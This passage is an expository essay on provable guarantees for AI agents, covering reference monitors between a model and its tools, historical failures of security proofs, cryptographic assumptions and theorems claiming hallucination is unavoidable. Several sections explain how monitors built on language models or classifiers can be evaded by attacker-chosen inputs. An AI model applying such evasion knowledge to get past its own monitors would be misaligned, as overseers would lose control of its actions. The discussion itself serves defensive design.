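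seL4 has the features Anderson asked for. A program reaches the kernel through six system calls, and five of them require a capability, an unforgeable token that grants the right to use a particular resource. (The sixth only gives up the processor.) The integrity proof shows that programs can't alter the kernel's data without authority. The kernel is also small, which matters a great deal for proof, because Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. By that estimate, a specification ten times as long would take a hundred times the work.

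Bhattarai and Vu put a reference monitor between an agent's model and its tools. The model proposes an action from a fixed list, and the monitor, a program that contains no language model, allows or denies it. They prove that no text the model writes can cause a denied action to be carried out, provided the monitor is correct and every action passes through it. The proof is short because this condition already includes Anderson's first demand and most of what needs to be shown. The developer of a real product must establish the condition by other means.

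The first demand is especially hard to meet for an agent that operates a web browser. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that such an agent acts through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks makes little sense, the paper notes, because the same click can delete a file or close a window. It describes a system called ceLLMate, which instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites. A purchase has to leave the browser as one of these messages, whatever the agent clicks.

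### Why a component that is usually right isn't enough

Suppose the inbox assistant can send mail and a neural classifier judges whether each outgoing message is legitimate. An engineer can prove that no message leaves without the classifier's approval. To conclude that no illegitimate message leaves, the engineer must also assume that the classifier is right about every message. This puts the classifier in the trusted base, even though it is almost certainly wrong about some message.

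The weaker guarantee that remains is that an illegitimate message leaves only if the classifier makes a mistake. If the chance of a mistake on any one message is at most q, the chance of at least one mistake in n messages is at most n × q. If q is one in 10,000, the bound for a thousand messages is 10%. Even if the proof for the rest of the system is flawless, the overall guarantee is now a probability, and like any tested failure rate, it doesn't cover messages that an attacker has chosen.

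Christodorescu and colleagues contrast such a component with the no-execute bit, which processors set on regions of memory so that data stored there never runs as instructions. Defences against many attacks rely on this bit because it works every time, and they ask readers to imagine building those defences on a bit that works only with some probability. They give three reasons why a language model in the trusted base is like the probabilistic bit. A monitor that correctly denies 99% of unauthorised requests still allows 1%, which attackers can exploit. Nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a policy, and its continuous internal representations let attackers search efficiently for inputs that look harmless but cause a violation. They consider provable defences on such a base "perhaps impossible".

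Randomness in a model's answers, another cause given in the paper, is probably the least important part of the problem. A developer can make a model deterministic by always taking its most likely next word, but it will then make the same mistakes every time. A universal guarantee requires the component to be right on every input, which determinism doesn't ensure.

Hardware can fail too. The seL4 Foundation concedes that a cosmic ray can change a bit in memory and void seL4's guarantees, so every guarantee is arguably a matter of probability. An attacker can't make cosmic rays more frequent by changing the wording of an email, so engineers can measure the rate of these faults and expect it to hold when someone hostile is using the machine. Attackers can cause other hardware faults on purpose. Rowhammer, for example, flips bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. Heiser says that "all bets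 are off" in such cases.

Developers can use a classifier without weakening a guarantee if the classifier can only block actions. Suppose a fixed rule lets an assistant email only twenty approved addresses, and a message is sent only when both the rule and the classifier allow it. However badly the classifier performs, no mail goes to an unapproved address. It may block good messages or let a bad one through to an approved address, but the guarantee doesn't cover those errors. If the classifier can add addresses to the list, the guarantee depends on it, and it becomes part of the trusted base.

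Classifiers can also enter the trusted base less visibly. A developer might verify a program that keeps medical mail out of the shared calendar, and use a model to decide which mail is medical. The program then blocks everything the model labels medical, but lets a test result into the calendar if the model mislabels it.

Christodorescu and colleagues raise a similar problem with the rules themselves. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but an agent gets a new task with each request. If a user asks it to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", it should be able to open that issue on the software site GitLab and write in the comment box, and do nothing else there. Nobody wrote that policy beforehand, so something has to infer it from the request, and the obvious candidate is a language model. If the model got the policy wrong,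 the monitor would enforce it without catching the mistake.

The paper proposes writing such policies in restricted languages, so that an ordinary program can compute how each new policy changes the agent's overall privileges. That program could detect that a policy grants access to the whole project when an earlier one granted access to a single issue, but not whether the user wanted that.

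## Past guarantees that failed, and which part gave way

A monitor that enforces the wrong policy lets harm through even though its proof is correct. Computer security has a long record of guarantees that failed in similar ways, and researchers have usually worked out which part of the claim was at fault. In most of the best-known cases, the theorem was true, but people relied on it in conditions that didn't meet its assumptions.

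### Threat models and specifications that were too narrow

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol (a fixed exchange of messages) that lets two people on a network confirm each other's identity. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with Bob's public key but only Bob can unlock it. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, locked with his public key. Bob replies with her number and a new one, locked with her public key. Alice then returns Bob's number, locked with his public key. Each has now shown that they can unlock messages meant for them, and nobody else should know the two numbers.

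Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham published a logic for analysing such protocols in 1989. They used it to derive that Alice and Bob finish with the right beliefs about who shares the numbers. In 1995 Gavin Lowe found that Bob could finish convinced that he was talking to Alice when he was talking to an impostor. The impostor had to be a legitimate network user with whom Alice had started a conversation. Bob's reply didn't contain his name, so Alice couldn't tell that it came from a different conversation, and she decrypted Bob's number for the impostor.

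The derivation contained no mistake. The logic dealt with the beliefs of trustworthy participants, so it could not represent a participant who behaves properly towards one person and cheats another. Assuming that participants were trustworthy probably seemed reasonable when networks mostly linked colleagues. Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to the reply, then looked for attacks on the repaired version with a model checker, a program that explores every reachable state of a small system. It found none, and Lowe proved by hand that the result extends to systems of any size. An AI agent's threat model would have the same gap if it assumed that every website the user asks the agent to visit is trustworthy.

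WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s, failed because of a narrow specification. A device and a Wi-Fi router agree on a fresh encryption key through a four-message handshake. In 2005 Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and confirms both identities. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could still decrypt some of the traffic, using what they called a key reinstallation attack (KRACK).

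A WPA2 device encrypts each packet using a key and a counter value, and it must never use the same combination twice. Because radio messages often get lost, the standard allowed the router to repeat one of its handshake messages. A device that received the repeat would install the same key again, which reset the counter. An attacker who caused a repeat could therefore make the device reuse old counter values, which weakens the encryption even though the attacker never learns the key.

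Both proved properties still held under the attack. The proof covered how the two sides agree on a key but did not model when a device installs it, and the specification did not include the requirement that a device never use a counter value twice with the same key. Devices that followed the standard closely were more vulnerable. Windows and Apple's iOS escaped the main form of the attack because they ignored the repeated message, contrary to the standard. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues published a proof for the corrected protocol that does model key installation and counters.

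### A processor that runs ahead

Any proof about software needs a model of the machine that runs it. In the usual model, the machine finishes each instruction before starting the next. Real processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and executing them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, so the program computes the same answers as in the simple model. But the discarded work changes the contents of the cache, a small fast memory, and another program can detect those changes by timing its own reads.

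Suppose an engineer proves that a program checks every position before reading from a list, so it never reads past the end. The processor may predict that the check will pass and read past the end anyway. It then cancels the read, but the cache may already hold a trace of a secret stored next to the list. Researchers disclosed this kind of leak, named Spectre, in January 2018, along with Meltdown, which let an ordinary program on most Intel processors read the operating system kernel's memory.

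A theorem about a model of a machine remains true of the model even when the real machine fails. Theorems that stated their limits held up best. The confidentiality theorem for the seL4 kernel excludes timing, so Spectre, which leaks data through timing, did not contradict it. But a customer who read the theorem as "no program can learn another's secrets" would have been wrong.

Spectre did the most damage to designs that relied on software alone to separate programs sharing the same memory. Web browsers had run code from different sites in one process and trusted JavaScript's rules to keep them apart. Google engineers concluded in 2019 that no programming language's rules alone could protect secrets within a process on current processors, and Chrome moved different sites into separate processes. Researchers have since built models that include the processor's guessing, though each model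 covers only the kinds of guessing its designers knew about.

### Bugs next to the verified part

A distributed system spreads its work over several computers that must agree even when some of them crash. These systems are hard to build correctly, so they were an early target for verification. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington read and tested the code of three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

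"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems. Eleven were in the shim, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools, where a fault could make a failed check look like a success. The study found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, although such bugs are common in unverified systems.

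The theorems in these projects had the form "if the network and disk behave as described, the system gives correct answers". The shim was supposed to ensure that condition held, but it didn't always. An AI agent with a verified permission checker needs similar code to turn the model's text into a request for the checker, and the approved request into a call to an outside service. Judging by Fonseca's count, we should expect most of the bugs in that code.

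### Code that did not match its proof

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result of a computation. In machine learning, it limits what anyone can learn about a training example by studying the trained model. The limit has two parameters, ε and δ. For any outcome of training, with a particular example included or left out:

probability with the example ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

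The same must hold with "with" and "without" swapped. A developer usually achieves this by limiting each example's influence on the model and adding random noise during training. A proof then gives the ε for a given amount of noise.

In 2022 Florian Tramèr and colleagues audited the published code for a training method whose designers claimed an ε of 0.21, with δ at one in 100,000. Since e^0.21 is about 1.23, including an example in the training data should have made any outcome at most 23% more likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ. The auditors trained many small models, some with one chosen image and some without, and measured how well they could tell the two groups apart. They concluded with 99.99999999% confidence that ε was at least about 2.8, a level at which including an example could make an outcome about 16 times as likely.

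The code added too little noise because it mishandled the batch size, the number of examples it processed at once. So the privacy theorem described an algorithm that the code did not implement. Nobody had written the refinement proof needed to show that the code matched the algorithm.

Testing can't prove a universal guarantee, but an auditor who runs enough trials can refute a guarantee about probabilities if it is false. Developers who publish such a guarantee could run those trials themselves before anyone relies on it.

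### Security reductions and the assumptions under them

Most of the encryption that protects the internet has no outright proof of security. Proving that no fast attack exists on a public-key scheme would also prove that P differs from NP, which is still an open problem. Cryptographers usually prove a conditional statement instead, using a security reduction, which turns any successful attack on a scheme into a solution to a problem that people believe is hard.

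Michael Rabin's encryption scheme of 1979 has a short one. The owner picks two large secret primes and publishes their product N. To encrypt a number x, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. Decrypting means finding a square root among the remainders. Suppose somebody has a machine that finds such roots using only N. The reduction uses the machine to factor N:

1. Take N = 77 and pick a number at random, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves remainder 23.
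2. Ask the machine for a square root of 23. There are four possible answers: 10, 32, 45 and 67.
3. The machine doesn't know which number was picked, so half the time it returns 32 or 45. Suppose it returns 45.
4. Subtract: 45 − 10 = 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, which is a factor of 77.

If the machine returns 10 or 67, the person learns nothing and tries again with a new number. The chance that twenty attempts all fail is less than one in a million. The same steps work for an N with hundreds of digits, so anyone who can break the scheme can factor N. Breaking the scheme is therefore hard if factoring is hard.

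The reduction is a theorem, but the guarantee also depends on the assumption that factoring is hard. The evidence for that assumption is that many capable people have tried and failed to factor large numbers quickly. The theorem covers only an attacker who has nothing but the public number. An attacker who can get the owner to decrypt chosen values effectively has the machine the reduction assumes, and can follow the same steps to find the secret primes.

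### Hardness hypotheses that fell in October 2026

Computer scientists also use reductions outside cryptography, to explain why some problems resist faster algorithms. One such problem, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. Another, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The classical methods take about n³ steps. After decades without an improvement to either exponent, researchers adopted the hypotheses that neither can be improved.

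They then proved that many other problems were hard if these two were. A fine-grained reduction from problem A to problem B turns any algorithm that improves the exponent for B into one that improves the exponent for A. So if the exponent for A can't be improved, neither can the exponent for B.

In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hypotheses with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths. Claude discovered the central algorithm, the two authors simplified and strengthened it, and Claude then checked the main results in Lean, a programming language and proof checker.

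The new algorithm addresses a problem about triangles to which both 3SUM and shortest paths reduce. The problem involves a network with two large groups of N points and a small group of D points between them. For each pair of points, one from each large group, the task is to count the middle points linked to both. These counts form an N × N table, the product of an N × D matrix and a D × N matrix. The reductions need only about N²/√D of the counts. Computing those one at a time takes about N²√D steps, and computing the whole table with the best earlier methods takes roughly N². Claude's algorithm starts from a 1982 method for the whole table and skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. When D is small enough compared with N, this takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, fewer than one per table entry.

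Researchers had built the reductions to this triangle problem as evidence that it was hard. When the problem turned out to be easier than they thought, the same reductions gave faster algorithms for 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams regard this as a success for their field, because the connections between problems hold whether or not the problems are hard. They also say they had tried similar approaches before, using different algebraic identities, and failed. Decades of failure by experts had been the main evidence for the hardness hypotheses, and in this case it was misleading.

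The practical effect is tiny so far. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 1.017, before counting the new method's overheads. By that formula, the list would need 2^1250 numbers to halve the steps. But the hypotheses ruled out any improvement in the exponent, so even this small one refutes them.

Later the same month, OpenAI published a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed positive c. Yet according to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the algorithm that attains the paper's main bound just tries every possibility on any input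 with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, and no computer could store a larger input.

Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the consequences of a failed hypothesis can still be true. A stronger version of the hypothesis, which was refuted along with it, implied that a certain problem about lists of vectors has no substantially faster algorithm. The proof of that implication is still correct, but because its premise is false, it no longer gives any reason to think the vector problem is hard. Someone may yet show that it is hard another way. Similarly, when the assumption behind a security proof fails, the scheme loses the support of that proof, but nobody has necessarily broken the scheme.

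### Weakened assumptions in cryptography

Cryptographers distinguish between an assumption failing in theory and an attack anyone could carry out. NIST has adopted two schemes, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, that are meant to resist future quantum computers. Their security depends on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, being hard to solve. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems of this kind. As the problems grow, it runs much faster than experts had thought possible.

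Outside cryptographers assessed the result in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Against the smallest versions of the two standards, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than known attacks. The speed-up grows with the size of each structured component of the lattice, but the standards fix that size at 256 and add components to increase security. CIRG still expects the attack to improve, and recommends hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. An attacker would then have to break both schemes, so the guarantee would hold even if one assumption failed.

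Some cryptography has no reduction to a famous hard problem. AES, a widely used cipher, is trusted because it has survived attacks since the 1990s. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher, and a more serious attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Neither attack affected any system in use. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders could check the HAWK attack by running it against a weakened version of the scheme for a few hours. The AES result was harder to check. A Lean proof can help with such results, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

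### The weaknesses announced on 5 December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The public facts are few:

- The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so they aren't mistakes in somebody's code.
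- They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and they are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice results. NIST (2026) separately said that it remains confident in those standards.
- The companies reported them to the US government, which referred to them in a warning on 2 December.
- Both companies describe them as no immediate threat to the public, but plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

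Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its US partner. It confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and that it concerns algorithms now in use. The centre's chief technology officer declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involves quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

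Neither the companies nor the governments have named the algorithms or said how much easier the weaknesses make an attack. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. It isn't public whether the affected algorithms had security reductions and, if so, whether the assumption behind one of them failed. The joint statement doesn't mention the 3SUM and shortest-paths results or suggest a connection with them.

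The advice that the US National Security Agency published on 2 December doesn't identify the affected algorithms. It told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the advice doesn't say anyone has broken or weakened those methods, and that none of them is approved for US national security systems. The statements are good evidence that real weaknesses exist, since two companies found them separately and two governments have vouched for them, but they aren't evidence that any particular algorithm is broken.

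A failed assumption can also do damage retroactively. Matishak and Martin report an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, so replacing an algorithm does not protect messages already recorded.

AI products depend on the same mathematics. The inbox assistant with no send function uses a read-only token from the mail provider. If the provider recognises its tokens by a digital signature, anyone who could forge that signature could create a token with send permission and send mail from the owner's account without involving the assistant. The list of what a guarantee takes on trust should therefore include cryptographic assumptions and note how much effort has gone into breaking them. AI models now contribute to that effort, and CIRG asks AI companies to publish which systems their models failed to break and how much effort went into the attempts.

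### What broke, and what held

Apart from the December weaknesses, whose details are secret, each of these failures happened outside what its theorem covered: a dishonest insider, a key installed twice, a cache, a shim, a miscalculated amount of noise, a problem that wasn't hard enough. Most of the gaps stayed open for years, because people who relied on a theorem had little reason to examine what it left out. Lowe's discovery came 17 years after the protocol, and KRACK came 12 years after the proof about the WPA2 handshake.

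A theorem can also be wrong, especially when people check the proof only by reading it. The encryption scheme OCB2 was published with a security proof in 2004 and became an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in the proof and a practical way to forge messages. A proof checker is designed to catch such errors, provided someone has stated the theorem correctly.

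Machine-checked parts have done much better under attack. The best evidence comes from compilers, which translate source code into machine code. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah described Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. If the results differ for a valid program, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program.

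One of those compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith found bugs in CompCert, but in parts the proof didn't cover. Some were in the unverified first stage, which reads the source code. Another made CompCert produce an instruction containing a number too large to fit, because the formal description of the processor's instructions had left out the limit. After CompCert's developers fixed these bugs, the version then under development was the only compiler tested in which Csmith found no wrong code, despite about six years of processor time spent looking.

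AI is now doing this kind of search, with similar results. In April 2026 the researcher Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent look for bugs in lean-zip, a file-compression program with a proof in Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The agent ran more than 100 million tests and found two bugs, both in unverified code. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, which supports every compiled Lean program. The other could crash the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code.

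As with seL4, the defects were in code the proofs did not cover, so a tester with a week for the inbox assistant should probably spend little of it on the short piece of code that recognises the three requests.

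## Theorems that say hallucination cannot be eliminated

The proofs described so far show that some system can't fail in some way. Since 2023, several papers have instead offered proofs that hallucination can't be eliminated. Most of these proofs show something narrower than the papers' titles suggest, so they don't establish that every developer who promises a hallucination-free product is wrong. Each paper uses its own definition of hallucination and makes assumptions about the model or the facts, and a designer can often build a system that doesn't meet those assumptions.

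### A truth chosen to defeat the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines a language model as any program that takes a string of text and always returns another. It also assumes a ground truth, a computable function that gives the one correct answer to every possible string. A model hallucinates if, however long it is trained, its output differs from the ground truth on at least one string.

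Their proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List the models in order and number the questions. Then define the truth about question 1 as something other than the first model's answer, the truth about question 2 as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. In this small case, the truth is one more than the diagonal entries 7, 2 and 0:

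| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Truth | 8 | 3 | 1 |

Every model on the list gets at least one question wrong, because the true answer to question n is defined to differ from model n's answer. The list can be infinite, as long as a program can generate it, and it can include every stage of every model's training. The true answers are computable, because a program can run model n on question n and change the answer. In a second version of the proof, the true answer to question n differs from the answers of all the first n models. Model 3 is then wrong about question 3 and every later question, and each of the other models is likewise wrong about infinitely many questions.

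The proof fixes the set of models first and then constructs a ground truth that they all get wrong. In practice, the truth doesn't depend on which model a developer builds. For any one computable truth, the program that computes it gets every answer right. So the theorem rules out a single training procedure that would succeed whatever the truth turned out to be, but it doesn't imply that a model must make mistakes about addition or dental appointments. The proof also defines hallucination so strictly that "I don't know" counts as one unless it happens to be the ground truth for that question.

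*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) objects that infinitely many errors may still be rare. A model that errs only on strings longer than any user will type makes infinitely many errors, but users never see one. The paper argues that with enough good training data, the probability of an error can become negligible, though errors remain possible.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the theorem to mean that models can't fully correct themselves and need external aids, such as document retrieval and human review. But the theorem also applies to a model combined with a fixed set of documents, because the combination is still a program that turns strings into strings. An aid avoids the theorem's limit only if it supplies information about the particular truth in question, as checking the clinic's diary would.

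### Facts that appear only once

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives a minimum rate of hallucination. It concerns arbitrary facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. In the paper's setup, all statements of this kind in the training data are true, and a hallucination is a plausible but false statement of the same kind.

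The theorem applies to calibrated models. All the statements that a calibrated model generates with a given probability, say one in a million, occur in real text with that same probability on average. Pretraining, the first stage of training, pushes models towards calibration because it rewards them for matching the frequencies in real text.

The proof uses a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts the training data missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, Turing's method estimates that the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, the share of training facts that appear exactly once is an estimate of the chance that the next fact in real text is missing from the training data.

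A calibrated model must therefore give about that much probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of them are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

The bound gives no reason to expect errors on arithmetic, which follows rules, or on facts that appear many times in the training data. Article titles usually do, so the theorem doesn't explain why models became notorious for inventing references. The paper warns against concluding that hallucination is inevitable.

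### The birthday example

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". In their example, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Suppose the data contains 100 million exchanges in which someone asks for a person's birthday and gets the correct date. In 20 million of them, the person appears nowhere else in the data. If the other 80 million exchanges concern two million well-known people, then about 91% of the people appear only once, even though they account for only 20% of the exchanges.

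With at least 99% probability, the theorem gives

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share seen once, w is the number of wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. Here s is 0.2, w is 364 and N is 100 million, so the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.180, less δ. A perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18% of the questions wrong, if the questions come from the same source as the training data. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model does no worse than about 20.1%, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be. It weakens quickly with less data. For a million exchanges it is under 8%, and for 100,000 it falls below zero and tells us nothing.

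Suppose a model gives the right date for everyone in its training data and says "I don't know" about everyone else. It makes no errors, but the theorem still holds because the model is badly calibrated. Every question in the training data has a date as its answer, while the model declines to answer about 20% of the time. This makes δ about 0.2 and the bound negative.

In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) prove, in Kalai and Vempala's setting, that a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. A model innovates if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training data. Let K be the maximum number of statements that could be true and U the number of unseen statements. The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so any given one that the model might produce is true with probability at most K/U, which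 is tiny when there are many false statements. Adding training data doesn't help if the model keeps innovating.

The theorem depends heavily on that assumption, which fails wherever there is a rule to learn. For example, a model that has learned to add can produce a correct sum it never saw. The theorem's setting also defines hallucination oddly, since a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The theorem does not apply to the abstaining birthday model if "I don't know" appears in its training data, because the model then never says anything new. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce hallucination even if the model keeps innovating.

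### Producing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues derive their bounds from a more general link between generating statements and judging them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. To use a language model as the judge, accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. With V for the number of valid statements,

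error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The judge accepts an error only when the model gives that error a probability above 1/E, which makes the model fairly likely to generate it. It rejects a valid statement only when the model gives that statement very little probability. If the valid statements it rejects are common in real text, a calibrated model must put a matching amount of probability on other low-probability statements. Valid statements can take up at most V/E of probability, so the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because errors and valid statements each make up half the test.

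Some mistakes have nothing to do with rare facts. A trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two, can't tell whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind" when the pronoun came earlier. If the two cases are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. A better model fixes this error, but no model can work out an arbitrary birthday it has never seen.

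Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. Their counterexample to the wider claim is a system with a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It answers a limited list of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, works out sums such as 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This fully refutes the wider claim, but the system would answer too few questions to be a good chatbot.

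Kalai and colleagues attribute models' continued guessing after further training to the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give some. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 if it answers, and does better to decline.

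### The dispute over architecture

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, blame hallucination on the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, and reject the view that grading causes it. On their account, a transformer learns which words go together but has no access to the world the words describe. Where the training data is thin, it fills the gap with whatever continues the pattern. They argue that its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is and contain no information about what knowledge it has, so no change in grading can train it when to decline.

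Their evidence comes from experiments with a Licensing Oracle, an external program that checks each claim against a structured database of facts and forces the system to abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in these tests.

Ackermann and Emanuilov offer an argument and an experiment, not a theorem, and parts of their case are weak. They write that a transformer has no mechanism for withholding an answer, but "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other, and they accept that a model can learn to produce it. The disagreement is over whether a model can learn when to produce it. Kalai and colleagues cite research that found signals of accuracy inside models and in their answers to questions about their own confidence, which suggests that it can, at least in part. The statistical bounds don't depend on transformers, so they would also apply to a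 new architecture that was just as well calibrated. The success of an outside checker also doesn't show that a mechanism inside the model couldn't have done the same job.

Ackermann and Emanuilov have a stronger case about guarantees. A model that has learned when to abstain will sometimes misjudge it, so better grading makes hallucinations less frequent but can't guarantee that none occur. A fixed program that blocks every claim missing from a database can guarantee that each claim it lets through matches an entry. The counterexample from Kalai and colleagues also gets its guarantee by looking answers up, so the two sides agree more on this point than the rebuttal suggests.

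### Four properties that can't hold together

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, claims that no model can do four things at once when a question requires it to combine pieces of knowledge: be truthful, add no information beyond what it has, reveal everything relevant it knows, and give the best answer its knowledge allows. Karpowicz models the parts of a network as bidders in an auction, each trying to influence the response, and applies an impossibility theorem from the economics of such mechanisms.

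Even if the proofs are right, they don't show that a model must produce false statements. In Karpowicz's example, a user asks how some trade talks ended, and the model has information that the talks took place but none about their outcome. It could answer that the two countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it doesn't know the result. Karpowicz accepts that this answer is truthful and uses the available knowledge, and objects only that users may find it irritating. A designer who cares most about truth can give up one of the other properties, and Karpowicz suggests that medical systems might do so.

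In another of the proofs, a network shows a sign of hallucination if it combines its parts' predictions and becomes more confident than the evidence from each part alone supports. That criterion seems too broad. If two independent witnesses are each right 80% of the time and agree on a yes-or-no question where both answers were equally likely beforehand, their shared answer is about 94% likely to be right, so it is correct to be more confident in it than in either witness's answer alone.

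### Counting operations

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) base their argument on computing time. To produce one token from an input of N tokens, a transformer performs about N² × d arithmetic operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The count doesn't depend on the input's content, and one small model used about 109 billion operations on every 17-token prompt. Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt contains a task of size n, with n smaller than N, and the task takes n³ steps or more, the model will unavoidably hallucinate. They count a lucky right answer as a hallucination too. They add that one model can't reliably check another's work on such tasks. For example, checking by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest means comparing it with about 10^17 others.

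But N² × d limits the computation for only one token. A model that writes out its working can do that much computation again with each new token, so the total has no fixed limit. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that transformers allowed a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, including problems that take n³ steps. With no limit on steps, they can carry out any computation, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). Experiments in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) are consistent with this. On several tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did no better than random guessing with its reasoning switched off and was nearly perfect with it on, using a number of tokens that grew in proportion to the size of the problem.

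Sikka and Sikka doubted that reasoning would help, partly because each token still takes the same amount of computation and partly because token budgets are far too small for many tasks. In the first reason, they overlooked that the computation adds up across tokens. The second is right for tasks that grow exponentially, such as listing every possible string of a given length, but a model can decline those or pass them to another program.

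Some of their examples also fail under the paper's own assumptions. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps by the usual method, but writing both into the prompt takes at least 2n² tokens. The budget of N² steps for a single token is then at least 4n⁴, which already exceeds n³. They also list all-pairs shortest paths as a cubic task, but n³ is only the running time of a well-known method, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams published one with a slightly smaller exponent in October 2026.

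### What abstention costs

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. A system that must answer yes or no to every such question will therefore get some wrong. This argument doesn't involve choosing the correct answers to defeat a particular model, as the proof by Xu and colleagues does.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, takes that as known and asks how much a system can answer if it may also abstain. A system that always abstains makes no errors, so the interesting quantity is coverage, the set of questions to which the system is guaranteed to give a correct, definite answer.

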